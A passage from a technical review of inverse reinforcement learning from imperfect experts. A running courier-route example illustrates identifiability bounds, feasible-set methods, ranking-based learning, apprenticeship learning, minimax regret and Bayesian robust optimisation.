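Both bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but their constants are large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the dynamics allows a divergence of up to 4. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the expert uses 0.91, the bound is about 4.4. A divergence of 0.46 was enough to allow the courier's preference to be inferred backwards, so with errors of this size the bounds don't rule out such a mistake.

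### Testing the bound

Hong and colleagues therefore also measured the errors directly. They first used three small grids, each with a goal, lava and a waypoint where the agent could stop for a reward of 1. The goal's reward was 3, which the observer had to infer. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time, so a long walk past the lava was risky.

Some simulated experts underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when the waypoint would have been wiser. Others were myopic and settled for the waypoint. The researchers varied the strength of the bias and calculated each expert's behaviour exactly instead of sampling it. The error in the inferred reward was small when the true and assumed policies diverged little, and it grew with the divergence. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, because the same misjudgement of risk changed behaviour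 more in one grid than in another.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

To include real human errors, the researchers asked 10 people to play a simplified version and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The imitation served as the expert. The observer's model of the expert began as a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers mixed in more and more of the imitation. The closer the model came to the expert, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

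This last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each step improved the model by adding some of the exact policy it was meant to match, and researchers studying real human error don't have that policy to add. A psychologist's new model may be more accurate about gravity but less accurate about something else. The observer in each experiment also had to infer only one number, which could not include any potential shaping.

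### How both sets of theorems can be true

The theorems about wrong discount factors and dynamics differ from Hong and colleagues' guarantee mainly in which rewards they allow. Let the courier's reward be u for setting out on A and v for leaving the bridge, with nothing for B. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so in her model the log-odds of A are

u + 0.9v.

The weights (1, 0) and (181, −200) both give log-odds of 1, as does every point on the line between them, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Then c is zero, and Hong and colleagues' bound no longer limits anything. The flat direction is potential shaping, which the negative theorems rely on. Strong log-concavity therefore fails if every reward is possible.

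Now suppose the observer knows that u = 0 and has to infer only v. If the courier's discount factor is 0.91 and the log-odds are 1, v is 1/0.91 ≈ 1.10. The observer infers 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, an error of about one per cent. Skalse and Abate recognise this possibility and give an example in which the reward is known to depend on a single transition. A wrong discount factor then does no harm because it doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

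The restriction has to be true. The observer can always force a unique answer by choosing, say, the smallest weights that fit, which are about (0.55, 0.50), but if the courier's true weights are (181, −200), that answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true reward is the unique best fit under the true model. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined.

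The disagreement over the theorem about small changes in the policy comes from how the papers measure error, not from whether the reward is unique. The two couriers at 50.1 and 49.9 per cent differ in a single parameter, θ, and the Boltzmann model is strongly log-concave in it. Their values of θ are 0.004 and −0.004, so Hong and colleagues' distance between them is tiny, while the STARC distance is 1. Hong and colleagues' distance is appropriate if θ is in meaningful units, such as euros, and the observer wants to limit the loss. The STARC distance is appropriate if she wants to know the courier's ranking and does not know the scale.

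The observer can therefore get the ranking wrong even when the guarantee holds. She can be sure that A is better only if her estimate of θ is further from zero than the largest error the bound allows.

### What an observer can check

An observer can check strong log-concavity because, with unlimited data, only her own model has to satisfy it. If a courier makes one choice a day and the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer needs comparisons between routes that differ in enough ways to determine every weight. For longer tasks under the maximum-entropy model, she can use Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition to check in advance whether any combination of her features amounts to potential shaping.

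The condition can fail even for an ordinary-looking task. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If the expert goes up, the likelihood has two peaks. If there are only a few parameters, an observer can find such cases by calculating the likelihood across their whole range.

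She cannot check D, the divergence at the true reward, from the expert's behaviour alone. She can measure only the fit at the reward she has inferred. For the courier who overrates A by 2, that fit is perfect while D is 0.46, so an excellent fit is no evidence that the bound is small. To measure D, she would have to watch the courier pursue a reward she already knows, and then assume that the same errors occur when she doesn't know the reward.

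She also cannot confirm that the true reward belongs to the family she has assumed, since even a good fit in two environments could be a coincidence of two errors. She can at least repeat the inference with every plausible discount factor and see whether her conclusion changes. If A comes out better at both 0.8 and 0.95 under that family, the exact discount factor matters little for that conclusion.

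She can measure the real dynamics by timing the traffic on both routes. She can also try to change what the courier believes about them by giving the courier an accurate traffic report every morning. If the courier had been overrating A by 2 and believes the report, the log-odds will fall from 1 to −1, and the courier will take A on about 27 days in 100 instead of 73. If the courier keeps taking A just as often, either the belief was already accurate or the courier is ignoring the report.

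## Several imperfect experts observed together

An observer who doesn't know how a courier goes wrong may still have a rough idea of how much reward the courier's mistakes lose. If the courier has kept the job for years, for instance, the loss is probably small. An upper limit on the loss rules out some rewards without any theory of the courier's biases, and limits for several couriers together rule out more.

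### From a limit on errors to a range of rewards

Fix the scale as Kim and colleagues do, so that the rewards for routes A and B are non-negative and sum to one. Let x be the reward of A minus the reward of B, which then lies between −1 and 1. If A is better, the courier loses x on each of the 27 days in 100 spent on B, or 0.27x a day on average. If B is better, x is negative and the average loss is −0.73x. Suppose the observer knows that the courier loses at most 0.1 a day. Then

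0.27x ≤ 0.1 and −0.73x ≤ 0.1,

so x lies between −0.137 and 0.370.

A colleague drives the same trip, also loses at most 0.1 a day, and takes A on 95 per cent of days. For the colleague, the same calculation gives x a lower limit of −0.105 and an upper limit of 2, which excludes nothing on this scale. The true x must satisfy both couriers' limits, so it lies between −0.105 and 0.370.

Observing more colleagues helps only to a limited extent. If a courier takes A with probability p and loses at most ε, then x, the amount by which A is better than B, lies between −ε/p and ε/(1 − p). Since neither p nor 1 − p can exceed one, this range always includes everything from −ε to ε. Even if a thousand colleagues, each with a bound of 0.1, took A every day, B could still be better by 0.1.

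The observer can determine the sign of x if she also knows that the colleague does better than the courier. The colleague takes A on 22 more days in 100 and so earns 0.22x more per day, so x must lie between 0 and 0.370. If the observer knows that the colleague earns at least 0.05 more a day, x is at least 0.227. Kim and colleagues treat such comparisons as additional constraints on the reward.

Comparisons can also show that one of the observer's figures is wrong. A margin of 0.1, for example, would require x to be at least 0.455, which is outside the range. Upper bounds on the losses never contradict one another in this way. If the routes are equally good, nobody loses anything by taking either, so x = 0 satisfies every upper bound, including false ones.

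### Imperfect experts alongside an optimal one

A racing team that wants to infer its professional driver's goals may also have records of test drivers and juniors. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study this situation in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that one expert is exactly optimal and that the observer knows an upper bound on how far each of the others falls short from any starting state.

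The professional's behaviour shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. The bounds on how much reward the juniors lose limit how much worse their actions can be. Suppose the professional and a junior take different actions in the same state, both rewards are between 0 and 1, and what follows is the same either way. The professional's choice rules out half of all pairs of rewards. Knowing that the junior loses at most 0.5 rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs, and a bound of 0.1 would rule out 81 per cent of them.

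For longer tasks, write ζ(s, a) for how much worse action a is than the professional's choice in state s, counting what follows. Poiani and colleagues prove that a junior with bound ξ adds one constraint for each starting state:

Σ (discounted visits to s) × π(a | s) × ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ.

Here π is the junior's policy, and the sum runs over all states and, in each state, all actions that the professional never takes there. The constraints therefore concern only the mistakes that juniors make. A junior adds nothing if they drive exactly like the professional, or if their bound is 1/(1 − γ) or more, since no driver could lose more than that. The constraints also don't reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping.

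The observer can also use a lower bound on the loss. If an optimal colleague always takes A and the courier's loss is at most 0.1, x lies between 0 and 0.370. If the courier's loss is also at least 0.05, x is at least 0.185. This rules out indifference (x = 0), which is impossible with upper bounds alone.

It is less clear where the bounds would come from. In one of Poiani and colleagues' examples, the junior is optimal for the same reward but uses a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, which limits the loss to

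2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, this comes to 10, which is the largest possible loss. An observer who knew γ′ could do better by requiring the junior to be optimal at that discount factor. In another example, the bound comes from how closely the junior's policy resembles the professional's. That bound is meant to hold for every reward, and if it does, it cannot exclude any of them.

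Using imperfect experts can also require more data. An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), considers an observer who can pick any state and action, then see what happens next and what each expert does in that state. In this setting, estimating the set of possible rewards is never easier than with the optimal expert alone, and it can be much harder if the other experts rarely take some actions.

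The two couriers show why. The upper limit on x is 0.1 divided by the share of days spent on B. If the observer estimates the colleague's share from a sample as 4 per cent when it is really 5, the limit rises from 2 to 2.5. An estimate of 26 per cent instead of 27 for the courier raises it only from 0.370 to 0.385.

Poiani and colleagues prove that sampling every state and action equally often is about as efficient as any method can be, provided that no expert's bound exceeds the smallest probability with which the imperfect experts take their actions. Smaller bounds also exclude more rewards.

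### Without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues drop the professional and keep only the experts with bounds. Let d_k(s, a) be the share of discounted time that expert k spends taking action a in state s. The expert's average reward is then Σ r(s, a)d_k(s, a), and its loss is how far this falls short of the best average reward any policy could get.

The best policy changes with the reward, which seems to make the constraint complicated. Kim and colleagues avoid this difficulty by introducing a number v(s) for each state and requiring

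v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a)v(s′) for every s and a,

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s) − Σ r(s, a)d_k(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every expert k,

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and ε_k is the expert's bound. The first line makes v at least as large as the value of the best policy. The second line therefore guarantees that no expert loses more than its bound. Conversely, if every expert is within its bound, the best policy's own values satisfy both lines. Everything is linear in r and v, so finding a suitable reward is a linear programme. A grid of 400 squares with five actions gives 2,000 rewards and 400 values, which is a modest problem for standard software.

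A new expert can only shrink the set of feasible rewards or leave it unchanged. The set shrinks exactly when the expert's bound is smaller than the most the expert could lose under a reward still in the set. Within the courier's range, the colleague could lose at most 0.95 × 0.137 = 0.130, at the lower end. The colleague's bound of 0.1 was smaller than this, so the range shrank, whereas a bound of 0.15 would have left it unchanged.

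Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that guarantees a new expert will shrink the set of feasible rewards. Suppose the experts so far have used 50 state-action pairs and a newcomer spends 20 per cent of its time on other pairs. One feasible reward assigns 1/50 to each of the 50 pairs and zero to all others. Under this reward, every earlier expert is optimal, while the newcomer falls short by 0.2/50 = 0.004. A bound below 0.004 on the newcomer's suboptimality therefore excludes this reward. The threshold is this small partly because the rewards are made to sum to one, which leaves little for each pair.

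### How close the set comes to the right rewards

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the gap, which is the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. If A is truly the better route, always taking A loses most at x = −0.105, so the gap for the two couriers is 0.105.

Their first recovery theorem applies when some expert, or some weighted average of the experts, behaves almost optimally. The gap is then at most

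(distance from optimal behaviour) + (average bound),

where the distance adds up the absolute differences in the shares d(s, a). The colleague differs from always taking A by 0.05 on each route, so the theorem limits the gap to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, about twice its actual size.

However, averaging does not combine the experts' skills. Suppose one courier is right every morning and wrong every evening, and another is the reverse. Their average is right half the time on each trip, which is as far from optimal as either courier alone.

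The other recovery theorem is meant for such complementary experts. Suppose the truly optimal policy would lose more than δ under some wrong reward r̃. To exclude r̃, the theorem needs an expert k and a right reward r′, meaning one under which that policy really is optimal, such that

- the expert's loss under r′ is within δ of its bound, so the bound is nearly tight, and
- the optimal policy's lead over the expert is larger under r̃ than under r′.

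The expert's loss under r̃ is the sum of the optimal policy's own loss, which is more than δ; the increase in that policy's lead over the expert, which is more than zero; and the expert's loss under r′, which is at least ε_k − δ. The total is therefore more than ε_k, so the bound excludes r̃. If this works for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues describe this as recovery through sufficient coverage, without a near-optimal expert.

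The condition is much harder to meet than that description suggests. Suppose a reward is positive only for something the optimal policy never does, such as 1 for B and 0 for A when A is best. The optimal policy gets zero under this reward, so it cannot have a positive lead over any other policy. Its lead under r′ can't be negative, so the lead can't be larger under this reward than under r′, and the second requirement fails. For the couriers, the theorem therefore applies only if δ is 1, the largest possible loss.

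Even a better proof could not remove the problem entirely. The observer can start with a constant reward and add a small bonus for something the optimal policy never does, so that the best and worst policies differ by exactly the smallest of the experts' bounds. Under this reward, every expert is within its bound, but the optimal policy falls short of the best policy by that full amount. If such a bonus is possible, the gap can never be smaller than the smallest bound. The same limitation meant that x = −0.1 could never be ruled out in the courier example. Complementary experts may each behave very differently from the optimal policy, but a small gap still requires at least one expert whose errors lose little reward.

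### What goes wrong when experts vote

Kim and colleagues also prove that two common alternatives can fail badly even when their own method would nearly recover the right rewards from the same data.

The first is maximum-entropy IRL with a separate, fixed β for each expert. Suppose A is best, one courier takes it on 99 days in 100, and ten others always take B. With β = 1 for everyone, the ten couriers' choices outweigh the one's, and the fitted reward favours B as strongly as the reward scale allows. If the good courier instead has a suboptimality bound of 0.01 and the others have a bound of 1, the ten couriers' choices don't rule out any reward, and the good courier's choices limit B's possible advantage to about 0.01.

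This proof assumes that the observer gives even the hopeless couriers a positive β. If she set it to zero, treating their choices as pure noise, they would not affect the fit. The proof is a fair objection to weighting experts badly, but a weaker one to probabilistic models of experts in general.

The second alternative is to learn from rankings of the experts. Suppose there are three routes and A is best. One courier always takes A, two take B on 97% of days and A on the rest, and a fourth always takes C. The observer is told, correctly, that each of the first three does better than the fourth. The standard method then gives all the reward to B, because two of the three comparisons favour couriers who mostly take B. The ranking leaves out that the courier who always takes A does better than those two, and adding those two comparisons would make the method rate A highest. The example therefore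 shows the danger of an incomplete ranking more than a flaw in using rankings.

### Portals and arithmetic

Even a small feasible set usually contains a constant reward, which is useless for choosing actions. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues therefore picked the feasible reward under which the experts most outperformed a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

They first used a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent had to reach one corner. Twenty portals, each with its own entrance and exit, could transport an agent that chose to enter. The optimal policy took the right action at every portal. In one version, the first expert knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on up to twenty. In the other, each expert knew about only one portal, a different one for each expert, and behaved as though the others did not exist. The researchers sampled 100 trajectories of 40 steps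 from each expert, gave every expert a bound of 0.1, and repeated the experiment on 20 random maps.

They then measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the selected reward, on average across the maps:

| Experts | Method | With 1 expert | With 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
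| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The test is harder when each expert knows only one portal. Nineteen of the 20 experts ignore any given portal, and maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward to their pooled behaviour, so adding experts hardly improved its results. The feasible-set method improved as the experts covered more of the portals.

The coverage theorem cannot explain this result, although Kim and colleagues say that it predicts the improvement. With every bound at 0.1, the gap for the worst reward in the set cannot fall below 0.1 in this grid, but the experiment measured only one selected reward, which scored 0.043. The rule for selecting that reward must therefore account for part of the success. The measure is also lenient in one respect, since a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0.

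The other experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2,000 arithmetic questions. Each answer took one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated experts knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of any other. After training, the model scored two answers to each of 200 new questions, a correct one and a nearly correct one that used one wrong tool. The win rate is the share of these questions on which the correct answer scored higher.

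With the feasible-set method, the win rate rose from 0.637 with one expert to 0.752 with all five, and averaged 0.702. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

The choice of baseline probably helped a great deal. The baseline answer gave "unknown" for every tool, which is what the experts wrote when they did not know one. Favouring the experts over this baseline therefore penalises their mistakes and rewards their correct calls. The maximum-entropy method, as Kim and colleagues describe it, had no such baseline. The experiment shows that the full approach, with both the baseline and the bounds, works on this task, but it doesn't show how much the bounds contributed.

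An observer outside a simulation would also have to find the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the learnt reward performs on held-out data. She would need a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the reward she is trying to find.

### Estimating each expert's bias

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) presents IRLEED, a method that requires no bounds. It assumes that expert i pursues a shared reward plus a personal bias e_i, with its own precision β_i. It fits the reward, biases and precisions together, inferring quality from the experts' choices alone.

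The courier's log-odds of taking A are about 1 and the colleague's are about 2.9. With both precisions fixed at 1 and θ as the shared advantage of A, the model requires

θ + e₁ = 1 and θ + e₂ = 2.9.

Any θ satisfies these equations if the biases are free. For example, θ could be 0, with bias alone explaining why both couriers favour A, or −5, with both strongly biased towards A. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many that fit equally well, and that the method might explain everything by personal biases. They reduce this risk by penalising large biases. For the couriers, penalising the squared biases gives the average, θ ≈ 1.95, with biases of about −0.95 and 0.95.

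The penalty works well if the experts' biases roughly cancel. Beliaev and Pedarsani designed their gridworld experiment this way, drawing each of five experts' biases from a normal distribution with mean zero and collecting 40 trajectories from each expert. Across 121 combinations of bias and noise, with 100 repetitions of each, policies from IRLEED did 30.3 per cent better on average than policies from maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when the experts were consistent but biased. In an example where the experts visited one corner too often, maximum-entropy IRL overvalued that corner and IRLEED corrected the mistake.

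IRLEED also scored higher on harder tasks than inverse soft-Q learning, a comparable method without the expertise model. On the game Lunar Lander, with noisy and biased experts, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the best expert's score, while inverse soft-Q learning achieved 0.68 times. Tests on two Atari games combined data from a trained program with recordings of human players. IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for inverse soft-Q learning.

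The human recordings differed from the program's data in colours and frame rate as well as in skill, so these scores don't show that IRLEED correctly identified human errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards only in the gridworld, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED's rewards are closer to the truth than those from ordinary IRL.

Another risk is that experts with a higher precision β have more influence on the inferred shared reward. This is sensible if consistent people tend to be right, but a courier with a settled false belief can also be very consistent.

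### Learning from rankings

A ranking gives the observer information about quality that the choices do not contain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If two demonstrations have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model gives the second a probability of

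exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

of ranking higher. T-REX trains a neural network to assign rewards that make the given ranking probable. A constant reward can't do this for demonstrations of equal length, since it makes every pair a toss-up.

The couriers show how a learner can then outperform everyone it has watched. Over 100 days, the colleague takes A 22 more times than the courier, so ranking the colleague higher implies that A is better. A learner that maximises the inferred reward takes A every day, which neither the courier nor the colleague does. The ranking doesn't determine how much better A is, because a larger x always makes the ranking more probable.

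Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which had to run forward as fast as possible. They saved a program at regular intervals while it learnt to control each robot, and recorded one run from each saved version. They kept only the worst runs, as few as nine in some tests. T-REX trained on pairs of 50-step extracts, labelling the one from the better run as better. Across these tasks and several Atari games, the learnt policies often scored more than double the best demonstration.

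For the robots, the researchers ranked the runs by the true reward, so the results show how much a correct ranking helps, but not whether people could provide one. Brown and colleagues report that T-REX also worked when the ranking contained considerable errors. It worked, too, when they ranked a learner's attempts in the order they occurred, which assumes only that the learner improves with practice.

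A later method from the same group, D-REX, generates its own ranking. As Kim and colleagues describe it, D-REX trains a copy of the expert, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and ranks the noisier versions lower. A copy of the courier takes A on 73 per cent of days, or about 62 per cent if it chooses at random half the time. D-REX ranks the noisier version lower and so infers that A is better. This assumes that the courier does better than chance, which for two routes means assuming a positive Boltzmann β. If the courier usually takes the worse route, noise improves the results and the ranking is backwards.

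### An error that every expert shares

Suppose both couriers listen to a radio station that wrongly reports jams on B every morning. B is really better by 0.5, so x = −0.5. The courier loses 0.365 a day and the colleague 0.475.

An observer who still believes that both experts lose at most 0.1 will conclude that x is between −0.105 and 0.370. The true value is well outside this range, but she has no sign that the bounds are wrong, because indifference satisfies both of them. If she corrects the bounds to 0.365 and 0.475, the range includes the true value again, but it now runs from −0.5 to 1.

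IRLEED does no better, because the couriers' choices haven't changed and its estimate is still about 1.95 in favour of A. Averaging over more listeners would reduce the effect of their individual biases, but not of the bias they share. D-REX also favours A.

A ranking can correct the mistake if its source doesn't share it. If the observer ranks the couriers by how early they arrive, and that is what they care about, the courier ranks above the colleague and T-REX will infer that B is better. But if a manager who listens to the same station ranks them by their choice of route, the colleague ranks higher and the mistake remains. A ranking also can't correct an error that both couriers make equally often, such as always parking at the wrong entrance, because it gives no reason to prefer one entrance to another.

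A newcomer who never listens to the station might take A on only 10 per cent of days. The newcomer's log-odds are about −2.2, which lowers IRLEED's average to about 0.6. The average still favours A because the listeners outnumber the newcomer. The observer can conclude that the newcomer is right only if she knows something about the traffic or the radio station that she can't learn from the three couriers' choices.

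## Methods that act without settling on one reward

The limits on the two couriers' losses left a range of possible rewards, some favouring route A and others route B. A dispatcher who needs to send out a driver tomorrow has to choose a route before that range can be narrowed. Several methods choose a policy without first settling on one reward, and some of them need no theory of the expert's mistakes.

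### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in each state is w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's features and w lists their unknown weights, whose absolute values sum to at most one. They summarise a policy by its feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's value is w·μ(π). Now suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for every permitted w,

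|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most one. The learner's reward is therefore almost the same as the expert's, whatever the weights are.

For example, suppose route A is one minute faster than route B and has two fewer traffic lights. Over 100 mornings, a courier saves 73 minutes and avoids 146 lights compared with always taking B. A learner with the same totals does as well as the courier, whether the courier wants to save time, dislikes the lights or enjoys stopping at them.

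To find such a policy, the algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most ε. It then mixes the policies it has found, using the weights only to find this mixture. The number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. With two features, γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 1 on a scale of 10, about 1,750 demonstrations are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

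This guarantee needs no model of the expert's behaviour, because the inequality holds however the expert chooses. But it does require the true reward to be a weighted sum of the features. If the true reward departs slightly from every such sum, the learner may do worse than the expert by an amount proportional to the departure.

But the inequality limits how much better than the courier the learner can do, as well as how much worse. If A is better by 1, the courier loses 0.27 a day by sometimes taking B, and a learner that matches the courier's features loses the same.

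### Playing against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by assuming that the observer knows the sign of each feature. She may not know how much a saved minute matters, but she knows that saving one is never bad. The weights are then non-negative, and they are scaled to sum to one. The learner chooses a policy ψ, possibly a random mixture of deterministic ones, to achieve

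v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

This is a zero-sum game. The learner tries to beat the expert by as much as possible, while an imaginary opponent picks the reward weights that make the learner do worst relative to the expert.

The learner's policy scores at least v* more than the expert's under the true weights, because the opponent could have picked those weights. The value of the game, v*, cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent moves first, and the learner can then choose the best policy for the opponent's weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

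Always taking A saves 0.27 more minutes a day and avoids 0.54 more lights than the courier's own choices do. The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on minutes, so v* = 0.27. The learner therefore takes A every day and beats the courier by at least 0.27. Christiano argued that a machine needs a model of an expert's mistakes to outdo the expert, but here the learner uses knowledge about the reward instead.

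The advantage disappears when the features conflict. Suppose A saves a minute but has two more lights. If the learner takes A more often than the courier does, the opponent puts all the weight on lights, and if it takes A less often, the opponent puts all the weight on minutes. The learner can avoid losing to the courier only by taking A on exactly 73 per cent of days, so v* = 0. The same happens if the observer doesn't know a feature's sign. Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative, but then any gain in one is a loss in the other, and the learner copies the expert again.

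Syed and Schapire tested their method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events a second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both figures exactly. Syed and Schapire's method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It had the same results without an expert, so the improvement probably comes entirely from the signs of the features.

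### Minimax regret

In the courier's case, the observer may not know any signs, but she does know a range. The limits on both couriers' losses place x, again the reward of A minus that of B, between −0.105 and 0.370. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines the minimax-regret policy as the one whose largest regret across all possible rewards is smallest.

Let the learner take A with probability q. If x = 0.370, its regret is 0.370(1 − q), because it loses 0.370 whenever it takes B. If x = −0.105, its regret is 0.105q. Values in between give smaller regrets. Raising q reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the best q makes them equal:

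0.370(1 − q) = 0.105q, which gives q ≈ 0.78.

The largest regret under any reward in the range is then about 0.082 a day, compared with 0.105 for always taking A and 0.370 for always taking B. The 0.082 is an average over the learner's random choices, so the learner can still lose 0.370 on a particular morning.

This method assumes a limit on the expert's loss instead of a full model of the expert's behaviour. When every reward might equally be its negative, the best a learner can guarantee is half the largest possible regret. This method can do better because the limit rules out many of the negatives.

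Other work applies worst-case reasoning to larger problems. *PAGAR* (2023) uses the largest regret over a set of candidate rewards in imitation learning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much performance an application loses because the reward is not identifiable, and give an algorithm for judging which of two policies is better in the worst case. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret over a list of MDPs that may differ in dynamics as well as rewards, which would let the observer include her doubts about the traffic.

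### Averaging over rewards

A worst-case policy gives no weight to how likely the worst case is. If every x in the range is equally likely, A is better by 0.13 on average and the learner should always take it. The choice of rule matters a good deal, even for two routes:

| Rule | Days on A | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed reward | 50% | 0.185 | 0.078 |
| Never do worse than the courier | 73% | 0.100 | 0.047 |
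| Smallest largest regret | 78% | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| Highest average reward | 100% | 0.105 | 0.012 |

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) computes the probabilities from the expert's actions. It starts with a prior distribution over rewards and multiplies the probability of each reward by the probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert with that reward would have acted as this one did. With β = 1 and a flat prior over the difference in reward between the routes, the courier's 100 mornings give a distribution centred near 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. This leaves almost no chance that B is better, but only because the model assumes that the courier doesn't tend to choose the worse route.

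Someone who cares only about average regret doesn't need the whole distribution. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so

average of (V*_R − V^π_R) = (average of V*_R) − (value of π under the average reward).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising the average reward. The learner therefore still plans with a single reward, but without having to assume that it is the expert's.

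The distribution matters again if the user wants protection against bad outcomes. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL, which maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst cases),

where λ, between 0 and 1, expresses the user's tolerance for risk. The second average, known as conditional value at risk, covers a chosen fraction of the distribution, such as the worst tenth.

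Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A is better by 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance that B is better by 1. Define performance as negative regret and the worst cases as the worst tenth. The learner always takes A when λ = 1, but takes it on only 23 per cent of days when λ = 0, which equalises its regret in the two cases. It switches abruptly between these policies at λ ≈ 0.85.

In small problems with known dynamics, BROIL is a linear programme. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Both versions depend on the behavioural model used to infer the distribution over rewards. If that model gives a reward zero probability, that reward cannot be among the worst cases, however cautious the user is.

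### What the average reward looks like

A Bayesian observer also has to choose a prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1, which appears neutral, favours some policies over others. For a Boltzmann courier with β = 1, the pairs of rewards that make the routes equally good form a line twice as long as the line of pairs that make A better by 1. Before the observer has seen the courier drive, the prior therefore favours a courier who takes A half the time.

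They replace this prior with one that gives all the relevant policies equal weight in the expert's environment, and derive the average of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. This average, or centroid, has a simple form under each of the three standard behavioural models. Up to scale and an added constant, it is

- 1 for the action the expert takes and 0 for the others, in the states it visits, if the expert is optimal;
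- ln π(a | s) if the expert maximises causal entropy;
- ln π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability if the expert is Boltzmann-rational.

The maximum-entropy case follows from Cao and colleagues' formula. The prior on each arbitrary state value v(s) is symmetric about zero, so the terms in v average to zero and only λ ln π(a | s) remains.

For the courier, the last two centroids are (−0.31, −1.31) and (0, −1), and both make A better by 1. One is the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which merely restates the policy, and the other is the logarithm that fits any record of choices. Averaging evenly over everything the behaviour leaves open thus produces a reward that restates the behaviour.

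Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the behavioural model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward. This policy can do better than a noisy expert, since the learner takes route A every day. The method can't correct for a courier who takes the worse route more often because of a false belief about the traffic.

The centroid is less convincing in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli simulated an expert on a ten-by-ten grid, then planned on a grid where each action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The learner tended to repeat the expert's actions, even though they now led the other way. This is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if it cared about where they led. An even average gives no way to distinguish these cases. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work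 found errors when it used the maximum-entropy version in new environments.

### When the expert writes down a reward

A programmer who writes a reward function is also an imperfect expert. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward w̃ as evidence about the intended one, w*. It models the programmer by

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × the true reward expected from a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment).

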